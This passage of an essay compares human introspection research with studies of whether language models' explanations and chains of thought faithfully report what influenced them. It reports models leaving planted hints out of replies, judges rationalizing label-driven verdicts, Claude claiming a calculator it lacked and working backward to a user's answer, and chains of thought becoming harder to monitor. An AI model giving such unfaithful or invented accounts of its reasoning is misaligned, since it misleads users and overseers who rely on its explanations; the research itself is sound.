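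Some of these rates fit the plausible-cause account. The models usually acknowledged the answer key, which is an excellent reason to choose an answer, and usually left out having given the same answer before, which is a poor one. The rate for an expert's opinion fits less well, since most people would accept that as a reason. Young instead describes the pattern as low rates of acknowledgment for social pressure and high rates for breaking rules. If the models were hiding embarrassing causes, we would expect them to omit the stolen answer key first, but they usually mentioned it. However, Young's version of that hint also told the model to use the information, which may have prompted it to mention the hint.

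Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A helpful hint leads to an answer that the model can also justify conventionally, so it can give that justification instead of mentioning the hint.

A model's figure can vary from one experiment to another. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's experiment and 39% in the earlier one by Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his scoring was more generous and the model may have changed in the meantime.

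### Cues that arrive in the background

A professor's opinion placed beside the question is hard to miss, but in everyday use much of what influences a model arrives less directly, such as through a document it looks up. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested such cues in August on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2.

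The models answered open questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt also revealed the user's leanings, for instance liberal or conservative. Sometimes a summary stated these leanings, and sometimes the model had to infer them from raw material such as emails or browsing history. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool return, which is the output of a program the model has called.

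The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. A passing mention of the user's views did not count. In all 15 models, the chain of thought recorded this decision less often when the preference was implicit than when it was explicit, and less often when it came from a tool return than from a user message. The gap between user messages and tool returns ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Misunderstanding probably does not explain the results, because when 11 of the models were separately asked to identify the preference from the material alone, each was right more than 80% of the time.

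However, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the cue is weaker evidence here than in Young's experiment. Gema and colleagues looked at questions on which a model was noncommittal without the cue but took a stance with it. Depending on the condition, between 43% and 58% of these answers matched the user's side. Each preference had only two sides, so an answer that took a stance for some other reason could easily match by chance. Answers matched least often when the preference was implicit and came from a tool, which is also when the chains of thought mentioned the cue least often. Some of them may therefore have been accurate in leaving it out.

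These experiments do not cover the most capable models of late 2026, which their developers keep closed. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October. They recommend five measures of how far outsiders can rely on a model's chain of thought, including faithfulness. Each measure had been reported by at least one company, but no company had reported all five.

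### Judges that praise clarity

The closest match to the stocking study comes from research on models used as judges. Developers often ask a model to pick the better of two answers and give a short reason. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash do this for 100 pairs of answers to general questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added labels with either the date each text was written or its type of author (person, expert, language model or unknown).

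When the first of two answers to a question was labeled 2025 and the second 1950, GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time. With the labels swapped, it chose the first only 42% of the time. The figures for Gemini were 58% and 42%. Both models also favored texts labeled as human-written over texts labeled as written by a language model.

None of the judges' reasons mentioned a label. The judges cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, much as the shoppers cited the knit and the sheerness. A rate of zero also avoids the problem with Nisbett and Wilson's awareness ratios, because the reasons left out the labels for every verdict the labels changed, even though we do not know exactly which verdicts those were. One weakness of this evidence is that the prompt for the general questions included instructions to consider correctness and clarity, so a judge that cited clarity was also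 following instructions.

False labels can change a model's explanation even when its verdict stays the same. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models compare a summary written by a language model with one from an older program that copies out key sentences. The models judged each pair once without labels and once with the source labels reversed. When the verdict did not change, the researchers measured whether the explanation had moved toward the qualities the false label suggested. They found substantial rationalization with false labels and with official-looking badges that carried no information. The texts were the same each time, so the new qualities in the explanation came from the label.

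### Position, length, context and nonevents

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially unaware of how an item's position affects their judgment, and position also influences model judges. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested models that judge material including images and found that many changed their preference when the researchers reversed the order of two responses. Extra words that did not change the meaning affected most models even more. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models preferred longer responses, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that fake references and rich formatting sway human judges as well as models.

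These studies showed an influence on the judge but did not ask the judge about it, so they cover only half of what a stocking study would. Young came close to testing the other half, whether models acknowledge the influence. His sixth kind of hint moved the target answer to the first position, which changed 186 answers. But he excluded these from his comparison of how often models acknowledged each hint, because his method looks for references to added text and reordering adds none.

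Marioriyad and colleagues looked for mentions of labels but did not test whether position mattered. GPT-4o chose the first of two stories in most pairs, regardless of which story had which label. Position could explain this, or the first stories may have been better.

A direct test would reverse the order of each pair of answers, keep the cases where the judge chose the same position both times, and ask the judge whether order had affected its choice. A test for length should use padding that adds no content. Otherwise, a judge that praises a longer answer as more complete may be citing a real difference that didn't cause its choice, as Freya did with her nightgown.

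Gema and colleagues found that models acknowledged a preference less often when it was in background material than when the user supplied it. This somewhat supports Nisbett and Wilson's prediction about context, though the models may sometimes have been right not to mention the preference. But when someone names a part of the context, people also say it affected them even if it didn't, as the film viewers did with the power saw. To see whether models do this, researchers would have to ask about cues that left the answer unchanged. Young scored chains of thought only when the answer had switched, so we can't tell from his figures whether models mention a professor just as often when the professor made no difference.

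The prediction about nonevents is further from being tested. Young, Gema et al., and Marioriyad et al. all add something to the prompt and check whether the explanation mentions it. Testing a nonevent would require removing something, such as the reference letter from a job application, and checking whether the model cites the missing letter or finds fault with what remains. The three studies also do not test whether models overlook causes that seem too small for their effects, or whether models' explanations get worse with delay.

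### Silence is not always ignorance

A model may leave out a cause because it has no information about it, because it has learned not to mention such things, or because it treated the question as a request for something else. Only the first reason would match what Nisbett and Wilson believed about the shoppers.

Young found signs that language models often leave a planted hint out of their replies even after mentioning it in their reasoning. He searched for words connected with the hint in the chain of thought and in the final reply shown to the user. They appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The models had usually just written about the hint, so missing information is unlikely to be the main reason they left it out. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgment.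 That may be too strong, because the prompt told the model to select one answer and did not ask what had influenced it.

Asking models to report what influenced their answers did not reliably close the gap between user and tool cues. Gema and colleagues told their models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and to state how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap on seven of the 15 models and widened it on four. On the three Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mostly because the models more often followed the user's message without acknowledging it. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning did not reliably close the gap either.

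Repeated attempts give another way to distinguish causes a model leaves out from causes it is unaware of. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought that omits a cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When three small models answered the same questions many times, they often mentioned a hint from a professor eventually. With 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B acknowledged it at least once in close to 90% of cases, although the other two models stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or in patterns of black squares. If a model mentions a cause in some attempts, it can report that cause even though it sometimes doesn't. It is more likely to be unaware of the causes it almost never mentions.

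*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) looked for suppression in a different kind of self-report, models' descriptions of their general tendencies. It found some, but removing it did not make the descriptions accurate. They were also generic enough to fit other models about as well. The result does not settle why models leave hints out of their explanations of particular answers, which the paper did not study.

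### Reasons written before and after the answer

Like the shoppers, the judges in *The Silent Judge* gave their reasons too late to affect the choice, because the required format put the verdict before the reason.

A chain of thought precedes the answer and can help cause it, but does not always. Anthropic's researchers traced three examples in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64 and wrote out its steps, and the trace showed that it did compute the square root of 64 along the way. In another, it needed the cosine of a large number, which it could not work out. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the trace contained no sign of a calculation.

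In the third example, the user added that the final answer seemed to be 4. The model still could not compute the cosine, but the next step was to multiply it by 5, so the model worked backward from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, the model produced reasoning that led to that answer instead.

The model invented the figure of 0.8 to justify an answer the user had already supplied, but the figure was also a working step, because the model could read it when multiplying by 5. Unlike a shopper's invented reason in the stocking study, which can at most affect her next choice, a model's invented reason can affect the answer it is supposed to explain.

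Whether a chain of thought mentions a cue is a separate question from whether it helps produce the answer. Researchers can test whether it helps by altering the text and checking whether the answer changes. Young describes a study in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded them. If the answer stays the same after all these changes, the written reasoning probably contributed little to it. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied considerably from task to task. A chain of thought could pass this test and fail one that checks whether it mentions a planted cue, or the reverse.

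The newest models may rely less on what they write. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models', and that the model could do many more tasks without any chain of thought. Google DeepMind also said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its chain of thought remained legible and informative. As models need their written reasoning less, a chain of thought becomes more like a shopper's explanation, because the answer may no longer depend on it even though the reasoning still comes first.

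## Does the self-report beat an outside observer?

When a model's explanation mentions a hint that changed its answer, the explanation is right, but it may still be a guess, since anyone who read the prompt could have suspected the hint. Nisbett and Wilson addressed the same problem in people by asking whether a person's report is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the situation and the response.

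This observer test comes down to a subtraction:

*self-advantage = accuracy of the self-report − accuracy of the observer's report*

Suppose Ana rejects 100 job applicants and names the deciding factor each time, and we know the real factors. She is right 90 times, and so is an observer who reads the same applications and guesses her reasons. Her self-advantage, which is her accuracy minus the observer's, is zero. Her reports are accurate but give no sign of privileged access, which is information about one's own processes that an outsider with the same public information lacks. Ben also rejects 100 applicants, but his reasons are more unusual. He names them correctly only 45 times, and observers only 25 times. His self-advantage is 20 points, so his reports contain private information even though most of them are wrong.

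A tie between Ana and the observer does not prove that she has no introspective access, because she may have looked inward and found exactly what the observer guessed. Ben may beat the observer because he remembers something the observer never saw, such as trouble with a former employee, rather than because he observed himself deciding. The result therefore depends heavily on what the experimenter shows the observer.

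### The applicant who spilled her coffee

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the test in 1977. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counseling job at a crisis center. The experimenters varied four details in the file: whether she was attractive, had a superb academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. They also told some participants that they would meet her. Each participant rated how likable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, then reported how much each factor had influenced each rating. The true effect of a factor was the difference in average ratings between participants who had and had not received it.

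The observers, who never saw the file, answered questions such as how much more they would like someone if they knew she was physically attractive. The table gives correlations, where 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgment | Participants' reports and observers' reports | Participants' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
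| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants explained their intelligence ratings almost perfectly, but the observers' guesses correlated at 0.98 with the true effects, so the self-advantage was −0.04. The observers could rely on common knowledge that a good academic record suggests intelligence and a spilled coffee does not. For the other three judgments, the participants' reports had little correlation with the true effects, and the observers' guesses were about equally inaccurate.

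Each of these correlations rests on only five pairs of numbers, one per factor, so the difference between −0.31 and 0.14 means little. The agreement between participants and observers is more impressive, because it appeared in all four judgments and the observers had much less information.

A later version of the experiment shows how self-reports can become accurate without better introspective access. In *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, Beauvois and Cambon (1997) gave a similar file to 96 business students, asking half to form an impression of the applicant and half to memorize details. The impression group's reports matched the true effects only weakly (0.25), while the memorizers' reports matched almost perfectly (0.97).

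This apparent gain in self-knowledge came from a difference in how the two groups judged the applicant, since their reports were much the same (0.85). The memorizers had formed no impression as they read, so they seem to have based their ratings on common beliefs about people and then explained the ratings by the same beliefs. For example, they rated the accident victim as more sensitive to other people's problems, as those beliefs would suggest, while the impression group tended to rate her lower. The impression group's reports also matched the effects on the memorizers' ratings (0.85), so strangers' theories were nearly as good a guide to the memorizers' judgments as the memorizers' own reports.

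### What averages can hide

Among other criticisms, Smith and Miller argued in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson's theory could not be proved wrong, because it treated inaccurate reports as failures of access and accurate ones as lucky guesses. The observer test partly answers this objection, because a self-report more accurate than observers' judgments would count against the theory.

Their statistical objection is harder to answer. Nisbett and Bellows compared average reports with average effects. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the participants like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and each participant correctly reported how it had affected them. The average effect and the average report would both be zero, so the analysis would not detect that the individual reports were accurate.

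Smith and Miller reanalyzed the data person by person and, according to MacCoun's *In Search of Introspection* (1983), found small but significant correlations. People who said a factor had raised their rating tended to have given above-average ratings. However, participants knew what ratings they had given. A woman who had just given a high score to an applicant who spilled coffee could infer that the spill hadn't lowered her rating, and so could an observer who saw the score. The observers in the original experiment had not seen any scores. The reanalysis therefore shows that people's reports contain information about them as individuals, but not that they got this information through introspection.

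MacCoun also describes experiments that gave observers more information. Wright and Rip had 140 high school juniors and their parents rank 32 imaginary colleges and then describe their own preferences and those of the rest of the family. People described their own preferences more accurately than their family members did, although the family members had done the same task and known them for years. But when Weiss and Brown had women record their moods and possible influences on them for two months, the women misjudged what had affected their moods, and observers gave almost identical answers.

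MacCoun found no obvious reason for the conflict. Perhaps the results conflict because people have to weigh the listed features deliberately when they rank colleges, but don't choose to feel gloomy on a Monday. This would fit Wilson's later view that people have privileged access to the causes of a response when conscious thought produces it.

### One hundred choices between homes

The largest recent test found a clear self-advantage. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. The procedure had four steps:

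1. A participant, the "decider", made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies. The options differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby.
2. She reported how much weight she had given each attribute and whether she had used any of three common shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute.
3. The researchers worked out from her 100 choices which weights and shortcuts she had probably used.
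4. An observer saw all her choices and answered the same questions about her. Observers earned more money for more accurate answers, and deciders did not.

The researchers calculated a separate correlation for each person, which avoided the averaging that Smith and Miller had criticized. Reported and actual weights had an average correlation of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of movies. In a separate survey, 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of only 0.44 for homes. Three guessed 0.80, and none guessed higher.

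Deciders beat the observers by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies, so the observers scored about 0.63 and 0.32. Deciders were less accurate about movies than about homes, but their advantage over observers was larger, as in Ben's case. They were worse at naming their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination, compared with 17% by chance. The deciders' lead over observers was also statistically weaker here.

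Some of the accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half the people choosing homes relied on one attribute and most of them only had to name it. Without them, the average correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

Deciders' advantage over observers could come from long familiarity with their own tastes. A renter who has always hated traffic can report that traffic mattered without having observed any of her 100 decisions. Morris and colleagues tried to rule out a version of this explanation by checking whether observers did better when their background resembled the decider's, and found that they did not. But an observer of the same age, race and gender still wouldn't know that the renter hates traffic. The deciders had private information, but it is less certain that they got it by introspection.

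These results contradict Nisbett and Wilson's claim that self-reports are in general no more accurate than observers' predictions, but they are consistent with the stocking study. All nine attributes were visible and sensible reasons for a choice, and the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nobody had to report whether a home's position on the left or right affected their choice.

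### Why people seemed to know less about choosing schools

*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) found much lower accuracy in a similar task. People chose among imaginary high schools and then reported how much each attribute had mattered. Across four studies, the correlation between reported and actual weights averaged from 0.34 to 0.54. The reported weights would have led to a different choice in 16 to 21% of decisions. Parents did no better than a general sample.

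Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap:

- **Amount of evidence.** In the first school study, each person made 14 choices among three schools, against 100 choices between two homes. Fewer choices give a rougher estimate of the actual weights, and a rough estimate lowers the correlation even when the report is right. Cash and Oppenheimer used a statistical method that partly compensates by drawing on the whole sample.
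- **Ways of choosing.** Morris and colleagues allowed for shortcuts and found that only 40% of people weighed up all the attributes in the textbook way. Cash and Oppenheimer used a standard method that adds up the value of every attribute, which may misdescribe people who look at only one or two.
- **Similar attributes.** Test pass rates, college entrance scores and enrollment in advanced courses all measure academic quality. A parent may know that she wanted a good school without knowing which of these numbers persuaded her.
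- **Attention.** The home and movie choosers knew that they should watch how they chose.

In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, Morris (2025) argues that people may miss many of their own mental processes because their attention is elsewhere, and that they could learn to notice them. He compares these processes to the person in a gorilla suit whom viewers of a well-known film fail to notice because they are busy with another task. He acknowledges that the evidence for this is mostly indirect. MacCoun's experiment gives it little support, because people who thought aloud or attended carefully while judging strangers did not explain their judgments significantly better than people without special instructions. But MacCoun asked them to attend to the task rather than to their own thinking.

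The two sets of experiments differ in all these ways, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of them. Cash and Oppenheimer also compared their results with earlier studies of reported weights, not with observers. The accuracy they found is close to the 0.57 for movies, where deciders had their largest advantage over observers, so the people choosing schools may also have been more accurate than observers.

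### A model predicts its own answers

Researchers run the test on a language model by using a second model as the observer. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, describes the results as mixed, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of observer.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict how they would respond to a prompt. For example, they asked what the second character of the model's answer would be, or whether the answer would be an even number. The model had to reply without a chain of thought. The researchers then ran the original prompt separately to check the prediction.

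At first, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned them, or trained the finished models further on a smaller set of examples. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, its accuracy on new kinds of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

To compare self-prediction with outside observation, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own behavior and GPT-4o to predict Llama's, using the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behavior. GPT-4o was generally the more capable model, but Llama predicted itself better by 17 percentage points. In a further experiment, the researchers changed a model's behavior by training it on another model's answers, without teaching it any facts about the change. The model's predictions about itself shifted toward its new behavior.

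This is good evidence that models have usable information about themselves that a well-trained observer lacks. But the successes were on simple tasks. The models struggled to predict features of long outputs such as stories, and the training did not make them better at related tasks. A model may also predict itself by silently working out its answer and then reporting the second character, which Binder and colleagues call self-simulation. A shopper could likewise predict which stockings she would pick by imagining the table, without knowing that their position would influence her choice. The result is therefore better evidence that models can report what they will answer than that they can report why.

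### When the observer is nearly a twin

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, pointed out another weakness, which is that Llama might beat GPT-4o at predicting Llama simply because their different training made the two models so unlike. They wanted to know whether a model's reports fit the model itself better than they fit a closely related model.

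They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences that were nearly identical except that only one was grammatical. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so its preference can be measured directly:

*direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)*

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, or whether each one was acceptable, and measured how strongly it favored one answer. They compared each model's stated preferences with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model. Some of the models were nearly identical versions of OLMo 2 that had started training from different random numbers.

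The more similar two models were, the better one described the other's preferences, and a model describing its own preferences had no advantage beyond that similarity. Privileged access should have produced such an advantage. A second experiment, on which word should come next, gave the same result.

The models usually answered questions about grammar correctly, but their answers agreed only weakly with their own probabilities. They seem to have answered from a partly separate store of knowledge about grammar, much as Nisbett and Bellows's participants could explain their intelligence ratings from general beliefs. A researcher who saw only the correct answers might have mistaken them for evidence that the answers came from the same knowledge as the probabilities. These models were not trained to predict their own behavior, so the result does not contradict what Binder and colleagues found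 after fine-tuning.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) took patterns from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and fine-tuned five models, including Llama 3.1 8B itself, to describe what kind of text produced each pattern. They scored the descriptions of new patterns against reference descriptions. They also tested the models on whole activations, which the training had not included, by checking how well a description predicted where the activation would be strong. Both scores in the table are out of 100.

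| Model giving the description | Match with reference descriptions | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the model described) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B explained itself better than Qwen3 explained it and, on whole activations, far better than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did. Li and colleagues take such results as evidence of privileged access. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier Llama model of the same size, explained Llama 3.1 8B just as well as the model explained itself.

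The researchers also fed the activations into each observer, so the observers had more than public information. Llama 3.1 70B stores its activations in a different format and needed a translation step. When the researchers did not train this step in advance, Llama's score on whole activations fell from 33.8 to 12.6. The self-advantage in this experiment therefore looks like an advantage in reading a familiar format, which a closely related model shares.

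### What a tie means for people and for models

Llama 3 8B is more similar to Llama 3.1 8B than any human observer is to the person observed. Two people may share a culture, and so share theories about why people like stockings, but their brains developed separately. Related models share training data and sometimes most of their training. A closely related model can predict another by predicting itself, so it may be using information that the test is supposed to withhold from it. Shared theories are the natural explanation when people do no better than observers, but when a model does no better than a close relative, shared internals could also be the reason.

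An observer model that is very different from the model it is predicting may lose to the self-report only because it is bad at imitating an unfamiliar model. Song and colleagues therefore compared models at many degrees of similarity and looked for a jump when the two were identical.

A model's activations normally depend only on its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and the text it reads. An exact copy reading the same text therefore computes the same activations. Unlike a person's passing thoughts, which are private to her, a model's passing states are private only from models with different weights.

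The best-known case of a tie between self-report and an outside observer concerns temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 whether its temperature was high or low. In one reply, at a low setting, the model described its recent responses as consistent and focused and correctly concluded that its temperature was low. Comsa and Shanahan considered this a minimal example of introspection, because the temperature had affected the text, which had then affected the report.

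*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether a model can judge its own sampling temperature better than an outside observer can. A model wrote a sentence and judged the temperature it was running at. The same model in a new conversation, and other models, then judged the temperature from the prompt and the sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the model that wrote the sentence was no more accurate than an outsider. Its reports followed the style of the text more than the actual setting. For example, it generally reported a low temperature after being asked for a "factual" sentence.

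We should expect the self-report and the outside observer to tie here. The software applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the setting affects the model's internal state only through the words selected. The experiment shows that an accurate self-report can come entirely from public evidence, but we can infer little from it about states that do exist inside the model.

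### Preferences assigned at random

Experiments on models also have some advantages over experiments on people. A researcher can't give a person a random taste in apartments and erase her memory of acquiring it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did something close to this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini:

1. They invented 100 characters, each facing one kind of choice. "Macbeth", for instance, was shopping for a condo.
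2. They gave each character random weights for five attributes, from −100 to +100. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.
3. They fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each character, without ever stating the weights.
4. They had the models make new choices as each character, and estimated from these the weights the models had actually learned.
5. In fresh conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

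Reported and learned weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random, or inferred them by rereading their choices, because the choices were not in the context window. Without the fine-tuning, the models' answers had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences they had not acquired through the experiment.

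This rules out the explanation that Nisbett and Wilson would have offered first, that the reports come from general beliefs about what people want in a condo. But a fair observer would be a different model that had seen the same 50 choices by Macbeth, and the original models knew nothing about the characters' choices. Such an observer might infer Macbeth's weights quite well, as the observers in the home study did for the deciders. Fine-tuning the models to act on a preference may also have taught them to describe it, so the description could be accurate without drawing on the process that makes the choice.

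*Worth the Weight*, from January 2026, describes two studies in which 436 people and four models chose between homes that varied on six attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. GPT-4o's reports were significantly less accurate than people's. Those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate as people's.

The newer models' self-reports are more accurate, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use them, but accuracy alone doesn't show how the models achieved it. If a model chooses homes in a conventional way, it can correctly describe how much weight it gives each feature by reciting the convention, and an outside observer could do the same. People's tastes vary more, so an equally accurate human report may contain more private information. Subtracting an observer's accuracy score from the model's and from the person's would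 show whether it does.

### Explanations that help others predict a model

The experiments described so far compare a report with a known fact about the person or model. Researchers can also test whether an explanation helps someone else predict what a model will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models this way, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

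A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will say about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of avoidable errors that the explanation removes:

*gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the explanation has removed 4 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 20%. Actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

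Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were consistently more useful, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers conclude that these explanations draw partly on privileged access.

This is some of the best evidence for ordinary explanations, because the researchers did not train the models to explain themselves. But two models can agree about one patient for different reasons. The outside model also had no special training on the first model's decisions, unlike GPT-4o in the experiment by Binder and colleagues, and a model nearly identical to the first would be harder to beat.

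Between 5 and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a respectable-sounding principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so that principle could not have decided both cases.

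When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Such failures mostly did not cluster around embarrassing causes. Mayne and colleagues suspect that the models mainly have trouble putting their most relevant criteria into words.

### A model against its earlier self

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) compared a model with an unusually similar one, its own earlier version. They recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when they removed a cue from the prompt, such as a hint that the answer was A. They then trained the model to describe these changes and to keep behaving as before. Its behavior still drifted slightly, so some of the descriptions it was trained on were no longer accurate.

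If the model had only learned to imitate those descriptions, its explanations should have matched its old behavior. On new questions where the old and new behavior called for different explanations, its explanations matched the new behavior 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments that depended on whether the prompt framed a story in the first or third person, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role.

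The researchers also copied activations from one prompt into another. Changes that moved the model's answer tended to move its explanation in the same direction (correlation 0.89), which suggests that the two share some internal processing. Without the training to preserve its old behavior, the model drifted further, and its explanations fitted the earlier version better, so the self-advantage disappeared.

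These causal reports are limited. The model states how its answer would change without the cue, which it might do by silently working out what it would answer in that case. This could reveal that a hint mattered, but not how the model reached its answer. For example, it could not reveal the two pathways Claude uses for addition.

### The kinds of report that pass

People's self-reports beat an observer's guesses mostly when the reasons are easy to notice but each person weighs them differently. A renter, for example, knows that she cares more about traffic than about the kitchen, while an observer has to work it out. The advantage disappears when everyone judges alike, as when judging intelligence, because observers are right too, and when no one would suspect the cause, because both are wrong.

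In models, training makes a large difference. Llama 3.1 70B beat an outside observer at predicting features of its own short answers, and Qwen3-8B did so at reporting whether a cue had mattered, but both had been trained for the task. Without such training, models' reports about grammar and temperature did not beat an observer. The explanations that Mayne and colleagues studied did, also without training, though the observer was weaker. Models described their own internal activations better than distantly related models did, but not better than closely related ones.

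None of these experiments compares a model's self-report with an outside observer's explanation on the question users most often ask, "why did you say that?" A researcher could do this by letting a hidden cue change a model's answer, asking the model that question, and asking other models, from very different to nearly identical ones, to explain the same answer given the same prompt. If the model named the cue more often than the others did when the cue had affected its answer, and no more often when it had not, its explanation would contain something that a reader of the conversation could not have guessed.

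## Choice blindness: defending a choice one did not make

To judge whether someone has explained a choice correctly, a researcher normally has to find out what caused it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick. They asked people to choose between two photographs, secretly handed them the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people did not notice the swap and gave a reason anyway. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

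With this trick, unlike in the stocking study, researchers can sometimes tell which individuals gave a wrong explanation for their choice. If a woman picks the photograph of a blonde and then says she chose it for the dark hair, her explanation is wrong.

### The card trick

The 120 participants thought they were in a study of facial attractiveness. The experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one she found more attractive. He then laid the photographs face down and slid one across to her. She picked it up and explained her choice while looking at it. To make a swap, he hid a card with the other face behind the visible one. He slid the hidden card across and covered the original with his sleeve. The picture was out of sight for about two seconds.

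Each participant saw 15 pairs. The experimenter made a swap on the 7th, 10th and 14th, and also asked for reasons on three pairs without a swap. Some participants had two seconds to choose, some had five, and some had no time limit. The researchers dropped two participants who saw how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps.

The researchers counted a swap as detected immediately if the participant gave any sign that something had gone wrong. After the last pair, the experimenter asked increasingly pointed questions, ending with whether the participant had noticed anything strange about the pictures, and then revealed the trick. Participants who then said they had noticed something like it could look through their photographs and pick out the ones that might have been swapped. The researchers counted a correct pick as a late detection, even if the participant also picked photographs that had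 not been swapped.

Participants noticed 46 swaps (13%) at once, and no more than 26% by this generous count. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time, but not when the two faces looked less alike. Even with unlimited time and the less similar pairs, they noticed at most 27% of swaps at once.

Before revealing the trick, the experimenter described a similar experiment to the people who had shown no sign of noticing and asked whether they would have spotted the swaps. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% said yes. They had been wrong about which options they chose, and they also overestimated how well they keep track of their choices.

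### Reasons that sound the same

Some of the reasons people gave for choosing the swapped faces referred to a feature that only the swapped face had. Others must have been about the original face, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said she had chosen the woman for her smile. Many were too general to assign to either face. Johansson and colleagues count the remark about the smile as truthful. It shows that some memory of the original face survived, but the smile may not have caused the choice, and anyone might guess that a smile was the reason.

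Raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap. They found no difference between explanations of real and swapped choices, and the explanations were about equally long.

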